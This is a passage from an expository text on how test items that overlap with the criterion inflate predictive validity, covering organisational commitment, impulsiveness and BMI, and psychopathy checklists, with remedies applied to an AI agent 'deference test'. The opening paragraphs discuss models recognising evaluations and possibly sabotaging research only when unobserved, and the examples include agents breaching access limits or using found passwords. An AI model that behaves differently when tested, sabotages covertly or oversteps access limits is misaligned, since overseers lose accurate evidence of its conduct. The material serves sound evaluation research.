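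A model might recognise a test from its environment or from its tasks, and this design separates the two. Both transcripts had the same tasks, so only the environment could reveal the simulation, and it seldom did. When the researchers used their sabotage scenarios instead, the models could tell them from real work and often pointed out that the situations were unusually sensitive. The simulated environment therefore comes close to meeting the condition on representative situations, but the sabotage scenarios do not, at least when compared with the institute's ordinary coding work.

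Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still be valid when models find its tasks suspicious. If the same tasks were equally common in real use, models would be suspicious there too, and the test would still represent their behaviour. This could apply to the deference test, where an agent that finds a colleague's password might suspect a trap, but real offices also contain badly protected passwords. The company could check its customers' logs to see how often such situations occur.

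The study found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but all those in the sample that people reviewed were false alarms. This is only partly reassuring, because a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will notice. If every model scores zero, the test also can't rank them, so its scores can't be correlated with how the models later behave in use. The results concern models from 2025, and Souly and colleagues expect more capable models to recognise evaluations more easily.

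A realistic environment also doesn't guarantee that behaviour in the test will match behaviour after release. Checking whether they match requires records of what models do in use. Williams and colleagues had such records in their study of simulated deployment. Their design meets every condition except independent recording, because the same graders scored the simulated replies and the later traffic.

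## Commitment, body weight and psychopathy: three disputes over overlapping items

Psychologists disagree about whether a measure of commitment should ask people if they want to leave their job, whether a measure of impulsiveness should ask about overeating, and whether a measure of psychopathy should count crimes. In each case, the items help predict an outcome they also resemble.

### Commitment and the wish to stay

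The Organizational Commitment Questionnaire (OCQ) has 15 items on people's attachment to their employer. Its developers, Mowday and colleagues, defined commitment in 1979 as accepting the organisation's goals and values, being willing to work hard for it, and strongly wanting to remain in it. Some items clearly reflect the wish to remain. In one, respondents rate how much they agree that a small change in their circumstances would make them leave.

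Researchers often compare OCQ scores with turnover cognitions (thoughts of quitting and intentions to quit), which they measure with a second questionnaire. Employees who want to stay will tend to say so on both questionnaires. Commitment could therefore seem to reduce thoughts of quitting even if the OCQ items that don't ask about staying were unrelated to those thoughts.

Bozeman and Perrewe (2001) examined this problem in three steps in *The effect of item content overlap on organizational commitment questionnaire-turnover cognitions relationships*. First, they used the judgments of 25 experts to identify six OCQ items as expressing a wish or an intention to stay. They then surveyed 172 alumni of a master's programme in business administration and ran a confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether a proposed grouping of items fits their correlations. The analysis showed that the six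 items shared content with the questions about quitting. Finally, they surveyed 330 hotel managers. Without the six items, the OCQ explained significantly less of the variation in the managers' thoughts of quitting, and the drop was larger than previous research had suggested.

The experts chose the six items for their content, not for how well they predicted the criterion, so the selection did not guarantee a drop in prediction. The drop is still ambiguous, because it would occur whether the items duplicated the criterion or measured a part of commitment that affects it. Shortening the scale probably explains little of the drop. The OCQ typically has a coefficient alpha of about 0.90, and removing six average items from such a scale would lower its correlations by only about 3%.

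Tett and Meyer (1993), in *Job Satisfaction, Organizational Commitment, Turnover Intention, and Turnover*, had earlier compared studies using the full OCQ with those using a nine-item version that leaves out the six negatively worded items. Several researchers suspected that those six items measured an intention to quit. The table shows the average correlations, before correction for unreliability.

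| Correlation of commitment with | Nine-item version | Full version | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 0.59 | 0.60 | No |
| Intentions or thoughts of quitting | −0.41 | −0.49 | No |
| Actually leaving | −0.13 | −0.24 | Yes |

If the nine-item version were simply a worse test, it should also correlate less with job satisfaction, but the two versions correlate with it about equally. The six items therefore seem to measure something specifically related to leaving.

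The result for actually leaving is hard to reconcile with the idea that the six items only inflate the correlation. If they merely repeated the questions about quitting, they should mainly raise the correlation with those questions. But the two versions differed most clearly in predicting who left, which is an event rather than a questionnaire answer. When Tett and Meyer held intentions constant, the full version still predicted leaving (with a weight of −0.14) and the nine-item version did not (0.00). The six items would not have added to the prediction if they only duplicated the questions about intentions.

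This comparison used different studies for the two versions, and only seven samples with the short version had data on leaving. Correlations with intentions also varied a lot between studies that used the same version, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Negative wording is also only a rough guide to content. One of the six omitted items is about disagreeing with the organisation's policies, while the short version keeps a positively worded item about accepting almost any assignment in order to stay. Bozeman and Perrewe instead had experts choose the items and compared the two scores within the same group of managers, although their criterion was thoughts of quitting rather than resignations.

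Other evidence suggests that commitment scores can predict who will leave. Porter, Steers and Boulian measured attitudes at four points over ten and a half months. Job satisfaction predicted departures better at first, but commitment became the better predictor over time.

Even explicit intentions to quit only partly predict quitting. In the studies that Tett and Meyer combined, intentions measured with several items correlated 0.39 with leaving and accounted for about 15% of the variation.

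### Does commitment matter apart from satisfaction?

The six items can also affect how researchers explain why people want to quit. Job satisfaction correlates strongly with both commitment and intentions to quit, so commitment could be related to those intentions only because committed people tend to be satisfied.

In that case, the correlation between commitment and intentions should equal the product of their correlations with satisfaction. After correction for unreliability, Tett and Meyer put the correlation between satisfaction and intentions at −0.697. Satisfaction correlated 0.681 with the full OCQ and 0.696 with the nine-item version. The calculation is

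full version: 0.681 × (−0.697) = −0.47

nine-item version: 0.696 × (−0.697) = −0.49

The observed correlation between commitment and intentions was −0.58 with the full version and −0.46 with the nine-item version. Satisfaction accounts for all of this relation with the nine-item version, but not with the full version. An employer relying on the full version would therefore try to increase commitment as well as satisfaction, while one relying on the nine-item version would concentrate on satisfaction.

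Which result to prefer depends on whether commitment includes wanting to stay. If it does, the nine-item version leaves out much of the part most likely to affect intentions. If it doesn't, the full version overstates how strongly commitment is related to intentions, because some of its items also ask about intentions.

Tett and Meyer found that satisfaction correlated with intentions to quit at least as strongly as commitment did, although only commitment is defined partly by a desire to stay. Averaged over all their samples, the corrected correlations were −0.58 for satisfaction and −0.54 for commitment. They had expected commitment to have the stronger correlation, partly because of this overlap in its definition.

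### Redefining commitment

Those who want to keep the six items can point out that Mowday and colleagues defined commitment partly as the wish to remain. Without that wish, the definition would cover only acceptance of the organisation's goals and willingness to work hard. Someone planning to move abroad might show both, and many people would hesitate to call that person committed.

Some researchers have divided or redefined the construct. Mayer's *Understanding employee motivation through organizational commitment* separates the desire to remain from what he calls value commitment, which covers shared goals and effort. He proposes that the two have different causes and consequences. If so, a single OCQ score can hide whether someone stays because they believe in the organisation or for some other reason.

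Colledani, Falvo and colleagues (2024), in *Further Evidence for the Validity of the KUT*, describe a more thorough redefinition. Klein and colleagues had criticised the OCQ for also measuring job satisfaction, identification with the organisation and intentions to leave. Klein and colleagues redefined commitment as a voluntary bond of dedication and responsibility to a target, such as an employer, a trade union or a goal, and wrote a four-item scale to measure it. This definition does not require a wish to stay, so researchers can test whether committed people stay.

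The new scale correlates 0.69 with an established measure of affective commitment, the desire to maintain one's relationship with the organisation. The two share just under half of their variation, so findings about one need not hold for the other. In a survey of 906 Italian workers, Colledani and colleagues found that the new scale explained some variation in work outcomes that affective commitment did not. But the workers reported their commitment, performance and other outcomes in a single questionnaire, so each person's habits of answering may have contributed to this result.

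Scales that treat commitment as one thing look less useful in a study with independent records. *Alternative Measures of Employee Commitment* compared several scales and a single item on attachment, all completed by customer service employees of an energy company. Their supervisors then rated their performance, and the company supplied performance figures and seven months of turnover records. The affective commitment scale and the single item accounted for almost all the predictive value of the other scales, including a unitary one. An employer that only wants to predict performance and turnover may therefore need very few questions.

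Affective commitment is one of three components in a well-known model by Meyer and Allen. The other two are needing to stay, for example to keep a pension, and feeling obliged to stay. Because all three concern staying, critics have argued that the model describes employee turnover rather than commitment. *An empirical test of conceptual arguments to retire the three-component model* examines that argument with a survey of 223 hospital nurses. Deleting a few items would not satisfy these critics, because they object to the definition of every component.

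Like the item "I plan to quit", the OCQ's six items measure nearly the same thing as thoughts of quitting, but they can legitimately be used to predict recorded resignations. A researcher could reasonably leave them out when analysing thoughts of quitting and keep them when analysing resignations.

### Overeating and body weight

Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Several studies have found that BMI correlates with the Impulsiveness facet of the Revised NEO Personality Inventory. The obvious interpretation is that impulsive people gain weight because they have trouble resisting temptation in general.

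In 2009, Terracciano and colleagues traced the correlation to two of the facet's eight items. One was about eating too much of a favourite food and the other about eating until one feels sick. The remaining six were about impulses in general or other temptations.

Researchers in Estonia later tested whether the correlation depended on particular items. They had data on 2,581 adults, and staff had measured each person's weight and height. The participants filled in a newer version of the inventory, and someone who knew them well (a partner in about half of cases) also filled it in about them. The researchers adjusted BMI for age, sex and education.

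If impulsiveness as a whole were related to BMI, it should matter little which items measured it. The researchers therefore left out each item in turn and tested whether the correlation between the remaining items and BMI changed significantly. They removed the item with the clearest effect and repeated this until no removal made a significant difference. In such a large sample, even trivial changes can be significant at the usual 5% level, so they used simulations to set a stricter threshold of 0.37%.

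The procedure removed three items, which were about eating too much of a favourite food, failing to control one's appetite, and finding it hard to control one's impulses. Some of the items correlated with BMI at close to 0.25. The item about impulses does not mention food, but people who worry about their weight may think of food when they answer it.

Two other facets showed a different pattern. People with a higher BMI were slightly more assertive and slightly less orderly, according to both their own ratings and those of others. In both facets, more than half of the items had roughly equal correlations with BMI, which suggests that the relation involved the trait rather than a few unusual questions, but these correlations were too weak for a formal test.

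The procedure needs large samples. In simulations with an eight-item scale, it removed the right items about 95% of the time with 500 people when the trait's relation to the outcome was 0.35. With a relation of 0.15, it needed at least 2,500 people. Many personality studies are much smaller, so researchers could easily attribute a correlation to the whole trait when it comes from only one or two items.

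### Contamination, or the route to weight gain?

The Estonian analysis identified which items mattered, but not why they correlated with BMI. It selected items partly by their correlations with BMI, which the experts in the OCQ study did not do, so the drop in correlation after removing those items can't be evidence that the original correlation was false.

The correlation is unlikely to come from the same people recording both measures, because staff weighed the participants, while the participants and their acquaintances described behaviour. The eating items are also not just another measure of BMI. Their correlation with BMI is 0.25, which corresponds to only about 6% of the variation in BMI, and a question about how much people weigh would correlate far more strongly with their measured weight. Some people who eat too much stay thin, and others gain weight for different reasons.

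The eating items may describe how people gain weight. Overeating is a direct cause of weight gain, so a test of impulsive eating should correlate more strongly with BMI than a test of impulsive shopping. If so, deleting the eating items would remove the behaviour that connects personality to BMI.

But the influence could also run the other way. People may notice that they are overweight and conclude that they eat too much, even if they eat no more than thinner people do. Impulsiveness scores also tend to change along with weight, which fits either direction. Ratings by partners and friends don't settle the question, because partners and friends can also see that someone is overweight and draw the same conclusion.

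A better test would follow people who have the same BMI now. If those who report more overeating gain more weight over the next few years, their present weight can't explain the difference. Researchers could also record what people eat and check whether the eating items predict intake equally well among thin and heavy people. Either result would help to distinguish a real eating habit from an inference about one's own body.

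Even if overeating causes the weight gain, it would be inaccurate to say that impulsiveness in general does. Someone who can't resist dessert may be very careful with money. The two eating items are good evidence about eating, but the other items in the facet give little support to the broader claim.

Later research looked at many more narrow traits. Arumäe, Vainik and Mõttus (2022), in *Body mass is linked with a broad range of personality nuances*, used three large datasets with different personality inventories. Nuances are traits narrower than facets, often measured with only one or a few items. The highest correlation between a nuance and BMI was 0.21, compared with 0.11 for the Big Five. In terms of variation explained, that is about 4.4% against 1.2%. (The comparison slightly favours nuances, since there are many more of them and the highest of many correlations tends to be a little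 too high by luck.)

Arumäe and colleagues also sorted items by whether they mainly described feelings, behaviour, thoughts or motives. BMI correlated most strongly with the behavioural items. This could mean that personality affects weight through behaviour, or that behavioural items are more likely to mention things people associate with being overweight. But some of the nuances that correlated with BMI, such as talkativeness, traditionalism and a preference for routine, don't obviously resemble body weight. Overlap with the outcome therefore can't fully explain why narrow traits predict it better.

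*A bottom-up approach dramatically increases the predictability of body mass* (2024) started from the items most closely related to BMI and grouped them into 14 factors, which replicated across datasets. Some of the factors, including altruism, worry and talkativeness, correlated with BMI, although earlier research had found no consistent relation between BMI and the similarly named NEO facets. This is probably because items within a facet relate differently to weight, so adding them up hides some of the correlations.

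Replication makes it less likely that the factors arose by chance. But according to van Bork and colleagues, a composite can explain an outcome only if its definition doesn't depend on that outcome. These factors don't meet that condition, because the researchers chose the items for their correlation with BMI. The factors may be useful for predicting body weight, but they don't show that "altruism", as usually understood, affects it.

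### Childhood psychopathy and conduct disorder

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes callousness, deceit and, on most accounts, impulsiveness. Parents and teachers use the Psychopathy Screening Device to rate children for similar characteristics. Burns (2000), in *Problem of item overlap between the psychopathy screening device*, compared its items with three psychiatric diagnoses: attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, oppositional defiant disorder (a pattern of angry and defiant behaviour) and conduct disorder (a pattern of seriously breaking rules and violating other people's rights).

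Burns found that the items overlapped substantially with the symptoms and associated features of these disorders. For example, one item concerns blaming others for one's mistakes, which is also a symptom of oppositional defiant disorder. He argued that the scale lacked items specific to psychopathy and so distinguished it poorly from the disorders.

Such overlap can produce a considerable correlation. By the rule for near-copies, if two 20-item scales had ten such pairs and the items in each pair correlated 0.70, the scales would correlate 0.35 even if their items were otherwise unrelated. A researcher who found this correlation might conclude that psychopathic children tend to develop conduct disorder, even though the two scales had partly measured the same behaviour.

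Frick, who had developed the scale with colleagues, replied on the following pages in *The problems of internal validation without a theoretical context* (2000). He objected to judging validity by items alone and maintained that psychopathy and the disruptive behaviour disorders have different conceptual foundations. This difference could matter for an item about lying. Frequent lying is itself a symptom of conduct disorder. In a theory of psychopathy, it is a sign of a deceitful personality, and the theory may predict that it occurs with a lack of guilt.

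This is a reasonable objection to counting similar phrases. Fever is a symptom of both influenza and malaria, and nobody would remove it from the description of malaria for that reason. But if every item appeared on both scales, each child would have the same rank on both, whatever the theories implied. Frick's position therefore requires at least some items that distinguish psychopathy from the disorders.

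Callousness is the obvious candidate for unique content, but whether it counts as unique depends on what it is compared with. DSM-IV, the American psychiatric manual then in use, listed callousness and a lack of guilt among the associated features of conduct disorder, but not among the symptoms that define it. Items on callousness therefore overlap with the full description of conduct disorder but not with a rating scale that lists only the symptoms. Burns included the associated features, which is a strict standard because almost any characteristic that often accompanies a disorder would then lack specificity.

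A practical way to test a callousness scale is to check whether it improves the prediction of later behaviour among children with equally serious conduct problems. If it does, it measures something that the symptom lists miss, even if half its items are redundant. DSM-5, the manual's 2013 edition, lets clinicians add "with limited prosocial emotions" to a diagnosis of conduct disorder, so they can now record callousness separately from the behaviour.

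### Crime as a part or a consequence of psychopathy

Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised is the most widely used measure of psychopathy in adults. A trained assessor uses an interview and official files to score 20 items from 0 to 2, for a maximum of 40 points. Some items concern personality traits, such as superficial charm and lack of remorse. Five concern antisocial behaviour, including juvenile delinquency, breaking the conditions of release and committing many types of crime.

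North American researchers usually classify people as psychopathic if they score at least 30. The 15 items outside the antisocial group are worth a total of at most 30 points, so a callous and manipulative person with no antisocial points would need the maximum on every other item. In practice, the cut-off therefore nearly requires a history of antisocial behaviour.

Cooke, Michie and Skeem (2007), in *Understanding the structure of the Psychopathy Checklist*, argue that the checklist confounds personality disorder with criminal behaviour. They discuss Britain's Dangerous and Severe Personality Disorder Programme, which used the checklist as a main way to select people. The programme's criteria required a functional link between a person's disorder and their future risk of crime. But an offender's crimes raise their checklist score, so assessors could use the crimes as evidence of the disorder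 and then use the disorder to explain the crimes.

Skeem and Cooke (2010), in *Is Criminal Behavior a Central Component of Psychopathy?*, object more generally to treating the checklist as psychopathy itself. A measure's items are only evidence about a construct, so including crime among them can't show that crime is part of psychopathy. Cooke and others had argued earlier that antisocial behaviour is better understood as a consequence of psychopathic traits. Cooke and Michie's alternative model accordingly uses only 13 of the 20 items.

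The dispute was unusually bitter. Jarrett (2010), in *What's this psychopathy hoo-ha all about?*, notes that Skeem and Cooke's paper appeared after years of delay, which reports attributed to libel threats by Hare's lawyers.

Hare and Neumann replied in 2010 that their critics had confused crime with antisociality. They regarded a broad, persistent tendency to violate social rules as part of psychopathy, but did not consider criminal convictions essential to it. On this view, a person can be antisocial without breaking the law, for example by exploiting friends or repeatedly neglecting obligations.

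The distinction answers part of the objection, since it allows for psychopathic people with no criminal record. It does less to defend the five items, because several of them depend on contact with the police, courts or prisons. Two people who exploit others equally could get different scores because only one was caught. An item about breaking the conditions of release is also hard to apply to someone who has never been in custody.

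Statistical models of the items can't resolve the dispute either, because antisocial behaviour should correlate with callousness and deceit whether it is part of psychopathy or a consequence of those traits. The two views differ about, for example, a callous, deceitful man who gives up crime at 40 because prison has become too unpleasant, while his personality stays the same. He has become less psychopathic if antisocial behaviour is part of psychopathy, but he is as psychopathic as before if it is only a consequence.

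Researchers have no agreed definition of psychopathy that could decide such a case. One prominent model divides it into boldness, meanness and disinhibition (poor control of impulses), but for each of the three, some leading researchers deny that it is a core feature.

### Prediction without the antisocial items

Psychopathy measures predict violence and other crime mostly through their items on antisocial and poorly controlled behaviour. Items on the interpersonal and emotional features more specific to psychopathy, such as charm and lack of remorse, contribute little at best. The full Psychopathy Checklist predicts violence about as well as tools designed only to assess risk, probably because it covers many of the same risk factors.

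Leaving out the behavioural half of the checklist would therefore weaken its predictions considerably. The effect of removing only the five antisocial items is less clear, because that half also includes impulsiveness and irresponsibility, which may predict crime even in people with no criminal record.

An invented example shows why the evidence on prediction is compatible with both definitions. Suppose the behavioural half correlates 0.30 with reoffending, the personality half correlates 0.15 with it, and the halves correlate 0.50 with each other. If both halves have equal weight, the total correlates

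(0.30 + 0.15) / √(2 + 2 × 0.50) = 0.26

with reoffending, which is less than the behavioural half achieves alone. The personality half adds nothing once the behaviour is known, since its correlation of 0.15 is just the product of 0.50 and 0.30.

Personality could still contribute to reoffending despite these results. Callousness might lead people into an antisocial way of life, which in turn leads them to reoffend. Its whole effect would then pass through the behaviour, as the effect of an unfair supervisor can pass through a plan to quit. The correlations would be the same if personality had no influence and merely accompanied the behaviour. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure callousness before the offending began and follow people over time.

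An item on past crime is mostly legitimate for forecasting, because past and future offences are separate events and someone with a long record may stop offending. However, assessors take past offences from official files, and researchers often use similar files to count new ones. If the police watch known offenders more closely, they will detect more of their later crimes, which inflates the correlation just as closer monitoring of employees who admit to theft does.

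Courts and parole boards should also be careful not to read a forecast of high risk as a finding about the person's lack of remorse. A high score may correctly indicate a high risk of reoffending mainly because the person has offended often, and a simple count of convictions might have shown much the same.

### Inflation and definition in the three disputes

The table separates the evidence about inflated correlations from the disagreements about what the constructs mean. Psychopathy has two rows because the arguments about children differ from those about adults.

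| Construct | Inflation | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Likely when the criterion is thoughts of quitting, much less so when it is a recorded departure | Is wanting to stay part of commitment? |
| Impulsiveness | Little sign of shared recording, but people may infer overeating from their weight | Does overeating indicate impulsiveness in general, or only a habit of eating too much? |
| Psychopathy in children | Shared symptoms raise correlations with scales for conduct disorder and related diagnoses | Can the same behaviour indicate both psychopathy and another disorder? |
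| Psychopathy in adults | Possible when official files supply both the score and the outcome | Is antisocial behaviour part of psychopathy or a consequence of it? |

Better data could settle most of the questions about inflated prediction. Resignation records, measured food intake and offences that don't depend on police attention would be more independent criteria than the usual ones. But they wouldn't show whether a committed employee must want to stay, or whether a callous person who obeys the law is a psychopath.

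The case for keeping the items also depends on who defined the construct, and when. It is strongest for commitment, because the developers of the OCQ explicitly included the wish to stay in their definition. It is weaker for the adult checklist if researchers defend the antisocial items by pointing to the checklist itself, because this confuses the measure with the construct, as Skeem and Cooke object. It is weakest for impulsiveness, because no common definition gives food a special place. The eating items can stay in a broad scale as examples of impulsive behaviour, but they can't support a conclusion about impulsiveness when the other items don't.

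## Ways to handle overlap without losing coverage

Researchers can delete an item that resembles the criterion, but they can also reword it, score it separately or record the criterion differently. The right choice depends on what the item and the criterion have in common, so researchers need to establish that first.

### Asking judges what overlaps

In blind expert sorting, researchers write each test item and each entry from the criterion's recording form on a separate card, shuffle the cards and ask experts to group those that describe the same behaviour. The experts don't know which cards come from the test. They also don't know how well any item predicted the outcome, since experts who had seen the correlations could easily find a resemblance in whichever items predicted best. The method adapts the sorting task that Colquitt and colleagues evaluated, but the experts match cards with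 one another instead of with definitions.

In the deference test, experts would probably group the forbidden-folder task with the auditors' entry for access breaches. They should also explain each match, because the groups alone don't show whether items describe the same incident or the same kind of behaviour on different occasions.

One judge is not enough, because people differ in how finely they distinguish meanings. Wood, Lowman and colleagues, in *Using Retest-Adjusted Correlations as Indicators of the Semantic Similarity of Items*, asked groups of 9 to 22 people to rate pairs of questionnaire items from 0 (completely different meanings) to 4 (essentially the same meaning). On average, two raters' scores correlated only 0.42 to 0.52, but the group averages had estimated reliabilities of 0.87 to 0.96. (The researchers had excluded four raters who hardly agreed with the others, which makes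 these figures slightly too favourable.)

Rating pairs is a lot of work for a long test. Henry, Wood and colleagues, in *Using multi-rater and test-retest data to detect overlap*, calculate that each rater must make 100 judgments to compare two ten-item scales, and 4,950 to compare every pair in a pool of 100 items. A language model can produce a first list of pairs that may overlap. Huang, Long and colleagues, in *Embedding-Based Semantic Analysis Approach*, used GPT-3 to convert scale items into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and then grouped items with similar embeddings. People should still check the list, because tasks that differ by a single word can test different things, as when one allows the agent to open a folder and the other does not.

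### Correlations adjusted for retest reliability

Researchers can also use the answers themselves to look for duplicates. Two items that measure exactly the same thing should correlate perfectly, but in practice they never do, because people don't answer even the same item identically twice. Wood and colleagues therefore compare the correlation between two items with the correlation of each item with itself:

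adjusted correlation = r_XY / √(r_XX × r_YY)

Here r_XY is the correlation between item X on one occasion and item Y on another, and r_XX and r_YY are the items' retest correlations. Suppose two items correlate 0.45 when people answer them a week apart, and their one-week retest correlations are 0.50 and 0.60. The adjusted correlation is 0.45 / √(0.50 × 0.60) = 0.82, so the items correlate with each other about 82% as strongly as they correlate with themselves.

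All three correlations must cover the same interval. When people answer both items within minutes, the same mood and level of attention affect both answers, which raises r_XY. Dividing that r_XY by retest correlations over a week would make the items look more alike than they are.

Wood and colleagues tested the index on 402 pairs of items from four sets of questionnaires. The index correlated 0.58 with the judges' ratings of similarity, compared with 0.52 for ordinary correlations within one session. But of the 15 pairs with the highest index values, judges considered only two to have the same meaning: "frightened" and "scared", and "afraid" and "scared". "Alone" and "lonely" were also among the 15, although judges did not rate them as even fairly similar. People who are often alone tend to be lonely, so their answers to the two items agree even though the words differ in meaning.

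The index is more useful for ruling duplicates out. None of the 230 pairs with values below 0.68 reached an average rating of "very similar". Henry and colleagues later studied 400 pairs from a much wider range of correlations. They found that the adjusted correlations matched the judges' ratings no better than ordinary ones overall, and did better only among the pairs that judges considered most redundant.

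AI developers can easily repeat a test, because an agent doesn't get bored or remember the previous run unless somebody lets it. But they have few agents to compare, so the correlations are imprecise. This is already true of a single correlation across 24 configurations, and the adjusted correlation combines several such estimates.

### How much comes from the rater?

Retesting does not remove the effects of stable habits, such as a tendency to give flattering answers, so Henry and colleagues add a second rater, usually someone who knows the person well. In their model, the correlation between two answers that one person gives in one session has three parts: what the items share, the person's general habits as a rater, and whatever affected that person on the day. Correlating answers from different sessions removes the effects of the day, and correlating one person's answer to X with a friend's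 answer to Y also removes the effects of the rater's habits.

The items "Am able to control my cravings" and "Easily resist temptations" illustrate the calculation. Their correlation was 0.56 within one session, 0.49 across sessions and 0.21 across raters. Under the model, the rater's habits therefore account for 0.28 of the 0.56, and the effects of the day for 0.07.

The items are nevertheless almost redundant. People and their friends agreed only weakly even about the same item, with an average correlation of 0.22, and changing the item as well as the rater lowered this only to 0.21. Dividing the second figure by the first (before rounding) gives an adjusted correlation of 0.97. This result is sensitive to small changes because the divisor is so small. If the second correlation had been 0.19 instead of 0.21, the result would have been about 0.88.

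In this model, habit also includes anything that only the person knows. Friends may never see someone's cravings, for example, so part of the 0.28 could be accurate self-knowledge.

The company can do the equivalent of adding a second rater by having one grader score the access items and another score the customers' logs.

### Deleting only duplicates within a facet

If two items in one facet really are duplicates, deleting one keeps the facet covered and loses little information. *Redundant Items, Overfit and Measure Bias*, a note on measurement, explains that an item should contribute "one item's worth of new information", which a repeated item doesn't do. In the same note, Roger Graves suggests counting each duplicate at half weight instead of deleting one.

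The deference test has no duplicates to delete. Any two of its items correlate at 0.20. Even if each item had a retest correlation of only 0.50, their adjusted correlation would be 0.40, far below the values at which Wood and colleagues found pairs with very similar meanings.

The company could still reduce the influence of the access and credential items by removing one from each facet or by counting all four at half weight.

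| Version of the test | Facets covered | Correlation with the auditors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| All ten items | 5 | 0.47 |
| Four access and credential items at half weight | 5 | 0.40 |
| One access item and one credential item removed | 5 | 0.39 |
| All four access and credential items removed | 3 | 0.26 |

Half weights work slightly better than removing two items because the average of two different tasks is less noisy than a score from one. Neither method removes the cause of the inflation, because the remaining access items still share any grading error with the auditors' figure.

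### Rewriting items and the ConGRe procedure

When an item and the criterion share only their wording, the obvious remedy is to change the wording. In *Grammatical Redundancy in Scales*, Alley, Kadolkar and colleagues develop a procedure called ConGRe for the related problem of items that repeat each other's wording. They distinguish conceptual redundancy, where several items concern the same concept, from grammatical redundancy, where the items are also worded almost identically. A scale needs conceptual redundancy because its items should all concern the construct. Grammatical redundancy lets even a very short scale reach the usual standards of reliability, but leaves less room to cover the rest of the construct.

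Three questions on whether an agent asks before deleting a file, a folder or a message are redundant because they differ only in what is deleted. Questions on whether it asks before deleting something, making a large purchase or acting on an ambiguous instruction cover more of the same facet.

In ConGRe, the test author uses indices from linguistics to measure how similar the items' wording is, identifies the repetitive items, and rewrites them without changing the concept. This happens before anyone has answered the items, so the author can't choose the wording that happens to predict best in one sample. *Grammatical Redundancy in Scales* also provides benchmarks for the indices and reports that authors can reduce this repetition without losing the usual psychometric qualities.

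The company could do the same with wording that its test shares with the criterion. If its tasks and its customers' instructions both contain the sentence "Do not open files outside this folder", the company could convey that limit in the test another way, such as through the folder's name or an earlier message from the user. The experts should then sort the items again without knowing which ones the company changed.

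Rewriting an item can make it lose its meaning, particularly when researchers adapt questions written for people to language models. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological testing applied to such models, treats it as an open question whether a construct such as personality means the same thing in a model as in a person. An adapted item may therefore look faithful to the original but miss the construct. Models are also sensitive to prompt phrasing, so a change that seems harmless can alter what the model does.

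If many agents rank almost identically on the old and new versions, the wording probably didn't matter. If the rankings differ, either the old version measured a reaction to its wording or the new one misses the construct, and the correlation between their scores can't show which.

Rewording an item also leaves its format unchanged. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. In some cases, rankings correlated more strongly between benchmarks with the same design, such as the same scoring format, than between benchmarks on the same concept. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, a measure of bias, resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than those on other bias benchmarks. Similarly, a rewritten access item could end up measuring reading comprehension if the limit becomes so subtle that only the most capable agents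 notice it.

### Scoring the overlapping items separately

The company can keep all ten items and report two scores, one for the four access and credential items and one for the other six. Customers can then see how an agent treats limits on access and how well it cooperates otherwise. Separate scores would have shown that the imaginary agent A failed all four access and credential items and none of the others.

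Short subscales are imprecise. The four items have a coefficient alpha of only 0.50, and a separate two-item score for each facet would have an alpha of 0.33. Reaching 0.70 would take about ten items per facet, or fifty in total. That is a lot for a questionnaire but modest for an agent evaluation, given that Zhang and colleagues used 286 tasks.

*Incremental validity principles in test construction* (2003) recommends that test developers define each facet precisely from the start, measure it with several alternative items, and check what each facet adds to prediction rather than testing only the broad construct. It also recommends that each item represent a single facet. A task in which the agent finds a password just after the user has told it to stop would break this rule, because a failure could belong to either facet.

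Separate scoring does not make the access score's correlation with the criterion more trustworthy. The four items alone correlate 0.63 with the auditors' figure, and if part of that correlation comes from a shared grader, the new subscale contains all of the inflation. People may also add the two scores back together, which restores the original test.

### Reporting the correlation both ways

Reporting predictive validity with and without the overlapping items takes little extra work. For the deference test, the company would report 0.47 for all ten items and 0.26 without the four overlapping ones, along with the average of 0.43 after deleting four items at random. Readers who consider the overlapping items illegitimate can use the lower figure, and no reader has to accept the company's view of what counts as deference.

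The report should include the uncertainty. If the company had tested 24 agents, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.73 for the full test and from −0.16 to 0.60 for the short one. These intervals overlap heavily, but the difference could still be real. Both correlations come from the same agents and six of the same items, so they share much of their error, and the difference is more certain than either correlation. The company should also calculate an interval for the difference, for example by repeatedly resampling the agents.

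This option gives readers the numbers but not the reason for the drop.

### Obtaining the criterion elsewhere

Changing the criterion leaves the test and its coverage untouched. The company can change the criterion's source, timing or context, and each change removes a different kind of false agreement. A new source, such as a second audit team, removes shared recording errors. Recording the criterion at another time removes temporary influences, such as an employee's bad mood on the day of a survey. A new context removes effects of the setting, such as those of a sandbox in which the simulated user refuses every unauthorised proposal.

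A second source is useful only if its errors differ from those of the first. Two automated graders built on the same model may misread a log in the same way, so people should check a sample of their decisions. The new record must also be about as reliable as the old one.

Measuring the outcome later creates a further problem with AI agents, because developers update them. If the company tests an agent in January and counts breaches in July, it may be comparing two models under the same name. A weak correlation could then mean that the test was poor or out of date.

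### Why partialling can change what a score means

Some researchers keep every item and try to remove the overlap statistically, which is called partialling. They use only the residual, the part of a score that the overlapping variable doesn't predict, as Salgado and colleagues did with the facets of conscientiousness. Multiple regression does the same to each of its predictors when they correlate with one another.

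Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006), in *The Perils of Partialling*, warn that the residual may no longer measure what the scale's name suggests. If two scores have a correlation of r, then

correlation between a score and its residual = √(1 − r²)

reliability of the residual = (reliability of the score − r²) / (1 − r²)

The residual still correlates 0.87 with the original score when r = 0.50, but only 0.44 when r = 0.90. It is also less reliable than the original score because the random error stays in it. If the original score has a reliability of 0.80, the residual has a reliability of 0.73 when r = 0.50 and 0.54 when r = 0.75.

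Researchers tested the effect of partialling, which removes the variance a scale shares with another, on data from 696 prison inmates. Some of the men had answered questions on proactive aggression, which is unprovoked and serves a purpose, and reactive aggression, which is a response to threat or frustration. The two scales correlated at 0.80. Before each was partialled from the other, their patterns of relations with 14 other measures were almost the same, scoring 0.98 on a similarity index where 1 means identical. After partialling, the similarity was 0.02.

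The residual scales also differed from the originals. The similarity between the original proactive scale and its residual was 0.41. The original proactive scores were related to fearlessness but not to coldheartedness, while the residual scores were related to coldheartedness but not to fearlessness. A researcher who combined these results could describe proactively aggressive men as both fearless and cold, although neither set of scores showed both.

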